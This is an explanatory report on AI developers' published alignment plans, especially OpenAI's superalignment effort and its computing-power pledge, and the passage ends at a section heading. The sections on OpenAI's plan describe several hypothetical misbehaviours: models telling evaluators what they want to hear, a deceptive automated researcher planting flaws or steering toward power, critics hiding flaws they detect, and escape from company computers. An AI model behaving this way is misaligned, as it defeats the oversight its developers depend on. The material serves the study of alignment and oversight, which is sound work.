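# AI developers' published alignment plans and what happened to them

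## What counts as an alignment plan, and how can it be judged afterwards?

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Since 2022, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI research arm) have published documents on how they expect to do this for systems that outperform the people supervising them. An alignment plan is a public document in which a developer says how it expects to align advanced AI and gives at least one method, resource or date that outsiders can check. The best known is OpenAI's superalignment plan of July 2023, in which the company promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured and set a four-year deadline.

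OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from 2025, uses "misalignment" for any AI behaviour out of line with human values, instructions, goals or intent, such as causing harmful side effects while acting for a user or undermining human control. OpenAI treats misuse, where a person uses a working system to cause harm, as a separate category. In its first plan, from 2022, OpenAI explicitly set aside the question of whose intentions should count.

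### Why human judging may not be enough

Developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that human judges prefer. The developer starts with a model trained on a vast body of writing to continue text. People compare its answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. OpenAI reported in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that people preferred InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to a model a hundred times larger without this training. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's original training. InstructGPT still failed to follow some simple instructions and was not always truthful.

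The method depends on judges who can tell good work from bad. Suppose a model writes 50,000 lines of code for a payments system and a reviewer has one afternoon to check it. She runs the tests, reads a few files and approves. The part she didn't read has a flaw that lets one customer see another's account. Training then treats the program as good work, just as it would a sound one, so it does nothing to steer the model away from such flaws. If flawed programs look tidier than sound ones, training favours them. In 2022 OpenAI gave a similar example, the task of finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and warned that its models might learn to tell evaluators what they wanted to hear.

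Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the difficulty to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. Anthropic also distinguished several ways human feedback can fall short. People may lack the knowledge to judge, the system may fool them, or they could judge correctly with enough effort but not at the volume that training needs. The code reviewer can't judge at that volume and may also lack the knowledge.

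This was a forecast about stronger systems. In 2022 OpenAI thought people were still fairly good at judging its models' work, but *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. A serious counterargument is that checking work is often easier than producing it, and OpenAI's 2022 plan relied on people being able to evaluate alignment research far more easily than they could produce it. AI systems can also help with the checking, an approach called scalable oversight. In one OpenAI experiment, people found 50% more flaws in summaries when they had critical comments written by a model, even when other people had written the summaries to mislead. But anyone can settle a dispute about a summary by going back to the text, and there is no comparably simple way to check a large program. OpenAI itself acknowledged that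 an AI assistant could amplify its own biases through the judges it helps. Anthropic still thought it possible in 2023 that existing techniques such as RLHF were largely sufficient. The plans depended on assumptions about how quickly people's ability to check AI systems' work would fall behind the systems' ability to produce it, and nobody had settled that question when the companies wrote them.

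### Research plans, safety frameworks and roadmaps

A research plan names methods that might lead to a solution. Examples include OpenAI's documents of 2022 and 2023, Anthropic's *Core views*, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a technical paper from April 2025. An outsider can check whether the developer did the work, published it and gave it the promised resources, but it is much harder to check in advance whether the methods will succeed.

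A safety framework has the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". When Anthropic (2026) revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it explained that a model that passes a set capability level, such as having biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, must have stricter safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Most of the risks they cover concern people misusing AI for weapons or cyberattacks, though Google DeepMind lists misalignment by name, and the South Korean company Naver and Elon Musk's xAI list loss of control. A framework is therefore only partly an alignment plan, but it does set out what the developer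 will do if alignment research is not ready in time.

A roadmap sets dates for deliverables. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as it stood on 19 October 2026, included a policy proposal on embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a developer) due on 15 December 2026, and a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements due on 1 July 2027. The second goal is harder to check because Anthropic redacts parts of the public version, so an outsider may have no full list to count against. Anthropic describes the roadmap's targets as public goals that it will grade openly, not as hard commitments. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy now held almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. The objection affects how much weight to give a target, but a developer can still meet or miss a target that has a date.

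Promises in all three kinds of document belong in one record, because developers move them from one kind to another. In *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that it would soon publicly commit to building models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It then made those commitments in a framework, which since February 2026 has required it to publish a roadmap. Anyone who followed only the research plans would miss the later commitments. Frameworks are also a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

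The table lists the main documents in order. Several of its dates and promises come from secondary sources. Anthropic's September 2023 promise to pause follows GovAI's description. OpenAI's 2025 principles are undated, but the blogger Reece (2025) quoted them as new on 5 March 2025. The table gives the target from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, as summarised in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025). Interpretability means reading what a model is computing from its internal activity. The Information reported OpenAI's October 2025 targets for AI systems that do research, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) covers the announcement that followed. Those targets concern AI research in general, but they matter for alignment because OpenAI's 2022 and 2023 plans both assign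 much of the alignment work to such systems.

| Month | Developer | Document | Main checkable promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI | *Our approach to alignment research* | Give outside alignment researchers access to a model once it can help them |
| March 2023 | Anthropic | *Core views on AI safety* | Tie development to safety standards in public commitments; let an independent organisation evaluate its models |
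| July 2023 | OpenAI | *Introducing Superalignment* | 20% of the compute secured to date; solve the core technical problems in four years |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 | Pause development and deployment if safeguards are not ready for the next capability level |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | *How we think about safety and alignment* | Develop ways for people to intervene in autonomous systems and switch them off; no date or resource |
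| April 2025 | Google DeepMind | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Pursue two lines of defence: train models to be aligned, and limit the harm if that fails |
| April 2025 | Anthropic | *The Urgency of Interpretability* | Reliably detect most AI model problems by 2027 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Research targets | AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and more advanced AI research by March 2028 |
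| February 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, with the first Frontier Safety Roadmap | Publish goals and grade progress on them; publish a risk report every three to six months |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Announcement on the research intern | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 |

### The verdict scale

Each promise gets its own verdict, since one document often holds several that turn out differently. There are six:

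- Kept: the developer delivered, on time, what an ordinary reader of the original wording would have expected.
- Partly kept: the developer delivered a measurable part, or delivered the whole of it late.
- Redefined: the developer changed what the promise demanded, through its unit, baseline, date or scope.
- Dropped: the developer withdrew the promise or stopped the work, and put nothing comparable in its place.
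- Not yet due: the date still lies ahead.
- Impossible to check from public evidence: the wording supplies no measure, or only the developer holds the facts.

A plan has to be judged against its original wording, because the texts keep changing. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, so "Anthropic kept its policy" means little without the version. Changing a date before it passes also counts as redefining a promise. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic moved the first phase of a security research project from 15 May to 30 September and published its reasons. The May promise is therefore classed as redefined, and the September promise is judged separately.

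Much of the evidence comes from the developers themselves. Researchers who scored companies on their 2023 White House voluntary commitments faced the same problem. A developer's statement that it finished something is weaker evidence than a published result or an outside check, and a verdict that rests on such a statement should be labeled as relying on the developer's own account.

A made-up example shows how much the wording of a promise matters. In January 2024, a company with 1,000 employees announces that it will put "a tenth of our staff" on alignment "by 2026". On 1 January 2026 it has 2,000 employees, of whom 80 work on alignment full-time. On 31 December 2026 it has 4,000, of whom 250 work on alignment full-time and another 300 work on it one day a week.

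| Reading of the promise | People needed | People in place | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth of staff at the announcement, full-time, by 31 December 2026 | 100 | 250 | Kept |
| The same, by 1 January 2026 | 100 | 80 | Partly kept |
| Tenth of staff at the deadline, full-time, by 31 December 2026 | 400 | 250 | Partly kept |
| The same, counting anyone who does any alignment work | 400 | 550 | Kept |

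The second row differs from the first only in the date, and the third differs from the first only in the baseline. The fourth differs from the third only in the unit. If each person who gives one day a week counts as a fifth of a post, the total at the end of 2026 is 310, and the company again falls short of 400. On 1 March 2026 the promise was either two months overdue or not yet due, depending on what "by 2026" meant. If the company publishes no staff numbers, outsiders can't check any of this.

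Now suppose that in June 2026 the company edits its page to read "a tenth of our researchers work on safety". It has 1,500 researchers and counts content moderators as working on safety, so it needs only 150 people and passes easily. This still counts as redefining the original promise. If the company had explained in January 2024 that "staff" meant full-time employees on the last day of 2026, that would have been a clarification, and the promise would be judged by the clarified wording. If two readings remain plausible and give different results, the fair course is to state both.

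Real promises have the same gaps. OpenAI's 2023 pledge set a baseline by promising 20% of the compute it had secured "to date", but a source told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's alignment team never learned whether this meant 20% each year, 5% each year or some other schedule.

### Limits of the method

A developer may miss a target because it learned something that justified changing the plan. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless", and described its own plans as short-term bets that it would alter as it learned more. OpenAI also expected its priorities to change, and hoped that even an unsuccessful effort would produce findings that help others to plan. If an experiment shows that an approach won't work, the developer is right to abandon it, but the verdict is still "dropped". A company that had merely lost interest could give the same explanation.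 Anthropic says in its roadmap that it will try to avoid making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot carry it out, which gives outsiders a useful test. They can look for what the developer learned, and whether it published that before the deadline or only afterwards. Anthropic's stated reason for the delay of May 2026 was that broader security work would do more for safety in the meantime. Outsiders cannot verify that judgement, but the reason and its date are on record.

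A kept promise, though, may not have made anything safer. Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data against its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. It did so, reported in October 2026 that the check had found nothing its existing reviews were missing, and stopped running it routinely. The null result is useful, but by Anthropic's own account the check added no protection.

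The scale also favours developers who promise little, so counting verdicts is a poor way to rank companies. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it could have defined its higher safeguard levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. OpenAI's 2025 principles give no date, so the company cannot miss one, whereas its 2023 plan specified a share of compute and a number of years.

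## How was OpenAI's superalignment plan supposed to work?

OpenAI set out the core idea in August 2022 in *Our approach to alignment research*, by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They described three lines of work: training models on human feedback, training models to help people evaluate difficult work, and training models to do alignment research. OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable models became, and thought one would be very difficult to find. It therefore aimed to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and have it look for better methods. People would spend more and more of their time reviewing research instead of producing it.

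OpenAI kept this idea in *Introducing Superalignment*, its announcement of 5 July 2023, but changed other parts of the plan. In 2022 the company believed it could probably build such a system without fundamentally new ideas, but in 2023 it wrote that it needed scientific and technical breakthroughs. It also added work on interpretability and on robustness (whether a model still behaves well when someone tries to trick it), two areas in which it had admitted in 2022 to investing too little. The new plan aimed at superintelligence rather than artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as a person in all areas. OpenAI explained that it chose the harder target because it was unsure how fast the technology would move. The announcement was also the first to give the idea a deadline, a share of computing power and a dedicated team.

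### What OpenAI promised

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the team together. Their goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". In July, on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (*24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*), Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 and gave interim targets. By mid-2025 he wanted to know which techniques would make an automated researcher trustworthy, so that most of the remaining work was engineering. By mid-2026 he wanted that researcher mostly finished, which would leave a year to use it on aligning superintelligence. Both targets assumed that somebody would have built a capable enough model by then. Leike said the team would have to tell the public if it missed its goal.

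OpenAI's announcement opened by promising "20% of the compute we've secured to date" and later added "over the next four years". Leike told AXRP that this was a share of all the computing power OpenAI could already use and everything it had ordered. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global problems, that OpenAI had set the computing power aside for the problem and not necessarily for his team, since another team might be better at running a promising method at large scale. A listener had asked whether a share of the computing power secured "to date" would look small as the company grew. Leike answered that the pledge should be compared with earlier spending on alignment, which it would more than triple. That was a fair measure of the effort's growth, but it did not answer the listener's question about spending on more capable models.

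The team had about 20 people in July 2023, and Leike doubted it would pass 100 within the four years. He expected it to grow by running AI systems instead.

OpenAI said in a footnote that solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that "convince the machine learning and safety community" that the company had solved it. This gave outsiders a say in whether the plan had worked, although the footnote doesn't specify how many researchers must agree, or which ones. Leike told AXRP that people easily convince themselves of things they have an incentive to believe, which is a reason to want outside judges.

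### Building a researcher that people can trust

The plan addresses what happens when people can no longer judge a model's work. Leike told 80,000 Hours that RLHF teaches a model to avoid mistakes that people would find, while developers want it to avoid all mistakes. As long as people can check everything, a model that has learned to avoid only the mistakes they would find behaves the same as one that has learned to avoid all mistakes. Once the work becomes too complicated to check, the two may behave very differently, and their past behavior would not show which is which.

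OpenAI planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does alignment research at about the level of a skilled person. Leike expected it to take over research task by task, rather than replace employees one by one. He expected the rest of the field to automate ordinary machine-learning tasks, such as writing and running experiments, while his team concentrated on questions particular to alignment, such as which experiment would do most to improve oversight. Leike corrected the many readers who thought the team wanted to build an excellent machine-learning researcher. He said other people would build the capable model anyway, and his team's job was to make it trustworthy enough that people could rely on its alignment research.

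He wanted to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. If human time is the limit, output can rise at most tenfold when people do a tenth of the work, a hundredfold when they do 1%, and a thousandfold when they do 0.1%. Supervision would also become thin, because at 99% each hour of human work would accompany 99 hours' worth of work by the machine. The plan therefore depended on aligning this one system, which OpenAI proposed to do by training it, checking the result and then testing the checks.

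For training, OpenAI turned to scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise other AI systems. The simplest helper is a model that writes criticisms. A person who struggles to find a bug in a program can often confirm one that the critic points out, so the critic is easier to supervise than the model that writes the programs. Developers can therefore train the critic first and then use it to supervise the other model. Leike wanted to try all the proposed kinds of help, including having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and measure which worked best.

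Leike had two measurements in mind. In the first, researchers plant a flaw in a piece of work, show people either the sound or the flawed version at random, and see how often they notice the flaw with and without help. The second tests whether the critic fails to report flaws that the underlying model can detect. Suppose researchers plant a flaw in each of 100 programs. They train a model to separate flawed programs from sound ones, and it flags 90 of the 100 without a false alarm. They then ask a critic built from the same model to review the programs, and it names the flaw in only 55. In at least 35 cases, the critic did not report a problem that the underlying model had enough information to detect. Leike called this difference the discriminator-critique gap. A small gap would be some reassurance that the model reports the flaws it can detect. Neither measurement needs an expert who knows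 the right answer, which is an important advantage in a field whose experts disagree.

OpenAI also wanted to study generalisation, meaning how a model behaves on tasks that differ from those in its training. Leike had hoped to avoid relying on generalisation by having people check a sample of the same kinds of task the model would do unsupervised. By 2023 he and Sutskever wanted to know whether a model trained on easy questions, which people can mark reliably, would also give honest answers to hard ones.

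The checks had to be independent of the training, because a model trained until it passes a test may only have learned to pass that test. Interpretability was Leike's main candidate for an independent check, since researchers can record everything that happens inside a model and look for signs of deception. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to write explanations for each of the roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model, though Leike said that on average the explanations were not very good. He thought the company might be able to align its AI researcher without interpretability. He also suggested training one model with scalable oversight and another with generalisation methods, then checking each model with the method that had not been used to train it.

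The last step was to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether the checks caught them. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into a building to test its security. The intruder only has to get inside and shake your hand. Similarly, researchers could train a model to hide that it was running a harmless command or coaxing a particular phrase out of a person. The team would not train a model to copy itself out of the company's computers, because it might succeed. The team wanted to find out how hard it is for a consistently deceptive model to pass the checks, and did not intend to fix the model.

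OpenAI would then run the trusted system on vast amounts of computing power. Leike described millions of virtual researchers who might do thousands of years' worth of work in a week. They would start by working out how to align their own successor. He expected the eventual solution for superintelligence to look quite different from current methods, possibly including mathematical proofs about how a system learns.

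### Why start with the next model?

Leike told 80,000 Hours that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that people alive today might not be able to solve that problem. He argued that they needed to align only the next model, which he called GPT-N+1, and that a model only slightly more capable than the last has fewer ways to fool its supervisors. If people can align a system about as capable as themselves, that system should be able to align its successor. The successor can then align the one after it, and so on up to superintelligence.

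Bootstrapping depends on each model being aligned well enough to work on the next. If, for illustration, each step has a 95% chance of success, the chance of getting through ten steps is about 60%, and if each has a 99% chance, it is about 90%. The steps could become safer as better tools arrive, or a later check could catch an earlier mistake. But a misaligned model could also make the next one misaligned, and people are least able to check the later steps. Bootstrapping replaces one large problem with a series of smaller ones, and adds the problem of knowing at each stage whether the last attempt succeeded. Leike accepted this, and said he worried much more about measuring how aligned a system is than about making it more aligned.

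Leike told the podcast AXRP that he saw an 85% chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. A play-money prediction market had put the chance of success within four years, a much harder condition, at 15%. Leike was encouraged that language models start out knowing a great deal about what people value, and that RLHF had worked better on them than he had expected. Researchers could also measure whether their methods were improving, and much alignment research consists of reading and writing text, which suits these models. Some of this evidence applies only to current systems, and Leike himself said that a model can understand exactly what people want and still not care about it.

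His most important claim was the premise of the 2022 plan, that judging work is easier than producing it. Buying a good smartphone is easier than building one, reviewing a scientific paper takes less effort than doing the research, and many mathematical puzzles have solutions that are hard to find but simple to check. These examples support the general claim better than they support applying it to alignment research. A buyer can try the phone and anyone can check the puzzle's solution, but nobody can yet test an alignment method on a superintelligence, because none has been built. Reviewers can judge whether an experiment was sound, but they have much less evidence for judging whether its result will hold for a far more capable model.

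Outsiders took the idea of using AI to do alignment research seriously before OpenAI's superalignment team existed. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay criticising how little alignment work was under way, calls this family of approaches probably the closest thing to an actual, plausible plan. In the discussion of Leike's earlier post on the idea, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one participant thought that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems mattered about as much as people doing the research themselves. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* argues bluntly that companies planning to have AI solve alignment are conceding that they cannot solve it themselves, and are relying on an untried technique for a problem of unknown difficulty. OpenAI had conceded the first point in 2022. The second is a good reason to demand strong evidence at every step,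 but does not by itself show that the technique fails.

The evidence since then comes from models that are not yet superhuman. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote that there was solid evidence that developers can manage the misalignment that appears as they scale up reinforcement learning. He also told Transformer, for *No, alignment isn't solved*, that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

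### Would the first useful system already be dangerous?

In 2022, OpenAI itself listed as a limitation that the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous without proper alignment, in which case the company would get little help from its own systems. In 2023, Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, said that a good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards a goal and understand in detail how AI systems go wrong. He asked what problems would be left for OpenAI to solve if it could make a system like that safe.

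Leike replied that the system did not need long-term goals. People could give it small, separate tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after reading a paper, and combine the results. They could also reward it for each step instead of waiting for the result of a whole project. This might make the system less capable, but that was acceptable because it did not have to compete with other products. He added that models trained to predict the next word have no built-in reason to pursue distant goals. Aligning a superintelligence would remain to be solved, because it would handle every kind of task, often with many copies working together, and people would need far more confidence in it than in a research assistant.

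That last reply answers Filan's question, but the case for small tasks is weaker. As Filan pointed out, choosing what to research next requires a view of the whole project, and the team would have to automate that task too to reach 99.9%. Leike thought that people could supply the wider goal in the model's instructions. That is possible, but dividing the work into small tasks gives less protection as the system comes closer to running the research. Filan also noted that models learn from text by people who pursue long-term goals. Leike expected models to learn such complicated patterns late, if at all, and wanted researchers to check.

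Leike again proposed measurement, saying developers could track how well each model lies or escapes from the company's computers and compare that with how much it helps with research. Rob Wiblin, the host at 80,000 Hours, asked what would happen if models learned to escape and do great damage before they became useful to the team. Leike was fairly optimistic that useful abilities would come first, but said he couldn't be sure. If the dangerous skills did come first, measurement might warn OpenAI, but it would not make the plan work. In that case, Leike advised developers to show their evidence, put more resources into alignment and slow down together, which would require agreements that he and his team could not make.

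### Could people spot bad alignment research?

The automated researcher might produce a paper with a subtle mistake, or it might deliberately recommend a technique that would give it or a later system more power. Leike himself described the second danger. He also conceded that peer reviewers have sometimes missed fraudulent research for decades, and that people are bad at finding bugs.

He replied that reviewers would have AI critics and interpretability tools, and that OpenAI would publish results so that others could examine them. He rejected the idea that people would simply trust a machine's solution and carry it out. These checks go a long way towards guarding against honest mistakes, because other researchers can repeat an experiment, and a critic that misses some errors is still useful if it finds many that people would miss.

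Deliberate deception is harder to address, because a deceptive model would plant flaws that it expects reviewers to miss. Leike's best tool against it was the discriminator-critique gap. If a model can recognise a flaw planted by another copy of itself, special training should bring that knowledge out. His rough calculation suggested that this needn't take much data. If a single neuron held the information, the number of examples needed to find it would grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so a model with 300,000 neurons would need about 18. He stressed that models don't store knowledge this way, so the figure shows only that the task may be manageable.

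Filan pointed out that the critic, which learns from people, might learn to write criticisms that merely sound right to them. People working with that critic would then train the next one to be more persuasive, and the flaw-detecting model might learn to look for whatever seems wrong to people. The gap between the two models could then be small even though both missed the real problem. Leike called the concern important and valid. He proposed having AI systems plant the flaws, since a person can confirm a known flaw more easily than find an unknown one, and testing the whole process on models trained to deceive. Those tests are worth running, but they show only that the process catches the kinds of deceiver that researchers know how to make. In 2023 he presented these ideas only as a research programme. When Wiblin asked what worried him, one of the first things Leike named was that scalable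 oversight might not work.

### Would the plan speed up capabilities as well?

Much of the daily work in alignment research resembles other machine-learning research, so a system that can do one can probably help with the other. Leike had acknowledged in March 2022 that a system built to speed up alignment might be close in design to one that sped up AI progress even more. He answered that machine-learning research would become automated anyway and that the main obstacle was model capability, so the alignment project would not change the overall pace. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this response confusing. The complaint has some force because, if rapid progress is coming anyway, OpenAI's team may bear little of the blame for it, but the plan still has to produce alignment results in time.

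Leike told the AXRP podcast that a company that used its new AI researcher to design a better model would still need months to train that model, and could use the researcher for alignment in the meantime. He also argued that far more people work on making AI more capable than on alignment, so if automation helped both groups equally, the smaller group would gain proportionally more.

Whether that is right depends on what "equally" means. Suppose there are 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 people working on capabilities. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, the two groups do the work of 1,000 and 10,000 people, and alignment is still outnumbered ten to one. If each group instead gets 10,000 virtual researchers, the totals are 10,100 and 11,000, and the gap almost disappears. Leike's argument depends on something like the second case, which the technology doesn't guarantee, because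 a company decides how many virtual researchers work on each problem when it divides up its computing power.

This made the 20% pledge central to the plan. If a fifth of the computing power for virtual researchers went to alignment, one would work on alignment for every four working on other things, a much better ratio than among the people in this example. But OpenAI had pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which would be only 5% of its total if that total grew fourfold. Leike was confident that he could get more if he had a good use for it. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI never gave the team even the original share.

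## What happened to the promised computing power and the team?

The superalignment team lasted a little over ten months, from 5 July 2023 to mid-May 2024. It began largely with existing OpenAI staff. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes posts in which Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined, and that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

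The effort also helped OpenAI keep its staff. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They reported that in spring 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stopped talking about endowing a prize and argued for an in-house team instead. They thought the promised computing power might be worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told them that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". This suggests that some researchers stayed partly because of the promise, but it isn't evidence of bad faith, since a sincere promise also keeps people.

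### Refused requests and the board crisis

OpenAI divided its computing power among its teams in a budget that it reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, cites half a dozen unnamed sources who said that the team's compute came out of this regular budget and that executives routinely rejected its flex requests. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, a vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. If the sources are right, the team competed for chips like any other, and OpenAI had not yet set aside a reserve for it.

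Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI or both. The company's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the clause, OpenAI had never enforced it and the company was rewriting its paperwork. The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, but as a result readers cannot judge what each of them was in a position to see.

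In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. The staff rebelled, the company soon rehired Altman, and Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part and left the board. At a trial in 2026, Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. If so, he already doubted the chief executive when he took on a team that needed the executives' support to get its chips. McCauley, another former director, testified that the board doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict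 sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI after the crisis, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Some news reports said he was leading the team remotely. Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to its work after Thanksgiving, in late November. They also said he had been the only team member with enough influence inside the company to win arguments about computing power.

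The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five backed Leike's account and said the problems worsened after the board crisis in November, but one said the team had faced them from the start. Both accounts could be true, since a shortage that began in July could have worsened in November. The team may have suffered because Sutskever, its most powerful member, had tried to remove the chief executive in November. But that would not explain a shortage that began in July, when Sutskever was still there to ask for what the team needed.

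The New Yorker's account gives some support to the idea that the shortfall began early. Farrow and Marantz reported that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The passage does not date the conversation. If Murati did say this, a senior executive considered the pledge unachievable, not just delayed.

### May 2024

Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his farewell post, in which he expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike resigned the same week. CNN (2024) reported that his last day was Thursday, and he publicly explained his resignation on Friday.

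Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities and that they had reached a breaking point. He said that in the months before he left, his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes struggling for compute, and its research was getting harder. Over the years, he said, safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In a longer extract quoted in a forum post, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, he also wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for its next generations of models, including security, monitoring and work on their effects on society. His disagreement therefore went well beyond his own team's compute, and a larger allocation alone might not have kept him.

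He had co-led the team, so of the people who have spoken on the record, he was in the best position to know. But he had just left after a dispute, and his posts confirm a shortage without giving a percentage to show its size.

After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the team's remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. According to a Verge report reproduced by techyes, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, would take over Leike's responsibilities. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed "to keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model", with rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical approaches to making future models safe.

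There was a reasonable case for spreading the researchers out. Those who work alongside the people training new models can test their methods on those models and may find it easier to get them adopted. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took that possibility seriously but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. The case against is that a dispersed group has no leader responsible for defending its budget and no budget line of its own, so even a sympathetic insider would find it harder to say how much computing power the work receives.

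OpenAI had presented the team as its main research bet on a four-year goal but closed it with more than three years left. The dedicated team therefore counts as dropped, although OpenAI never guaranteed how long it would last. Some of the work continued because some of the reassigned researchers could pursue similar projects elsewhere in the company, as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, later told Fortune.

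### What would a fifth have looked like?

Whether OpenAI broke its computing pledge depends on a schedule it never published. Suppose all the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work in a year. The promise of a fifth of this computing power over four years could then mean at least three things.

The promise could mean 20 units in total, which OpenAI could have spread evenly at 5 a year or mostly held back, spending 1 or 2 a year for three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the fourth. It could also mean reserving a fifth of the chips for the whole period, which gives 20 units every year and 80 by July 2027. According to one source, the team never learned which reading was right.

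| Reading | Units expected after ten months | Total by July 2027 | When an outsider could judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 4.2 | 20 | July 2027, or each July if the even pace was part of the promise |
| 20 units every year | 16.7 | 80 | From July 2024 |
| 20 units in all, mostly in the last year | 0.8 to 1.7 | 20 | July 2027 |

The only published estimate of the team's share of computing power is around 1% to 2%. It comes from the New Yorker, as relayed by the technology newsletter Tech Brew, and rests on four unnamed people who worked on the team or closely with it. An unnamed researcher on the team said that most of its computing power was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Some of the New Yorker's sources may also have spoken to Fortune,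 so the two reports may not be independent.

The estimate is also a share of the company's compute, whereas the pledge was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had 100 units a year to use, 1% to 2% over ten months would be 0.8 to 1.7 units. That is a fifth to two-fifths of the 4.2 units required at an even pace, and at most a tenth of what the yearly reading requires. If the company had averaged twice as much computing power, the team would have had 1.7 to 3.3 units, still below 4.2. To give the team 4.2 units, the company would have needed two and a half times its July 2023 total at 2%, or five times at 1%. The team could also have received less than these figures, because the pledge counted chips that OpenAI had ordered but might not yet have received.

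So the reported figure is far below the yearly reading and probably below the even one too. It fits the held-back schedule almost exactly. That schedule could in principle have suited the plan, which needed the most computing power at the end, once there were automated researchers to run. But Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute was already blocking the team's more ambitious ideas, and a company following such a schedule had good reason to tell the people leading the work. Murati's reported remark also fits badly with a plan to provide the computing power later.

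Delaying the compute would also have made the promise easier to keep, because a fixed 20 units becomes a smaller share of a growing supply. The company could meet the exact terms of its promise and still leave the early research that the plan depended on without enough compute.

### The reply to the senators

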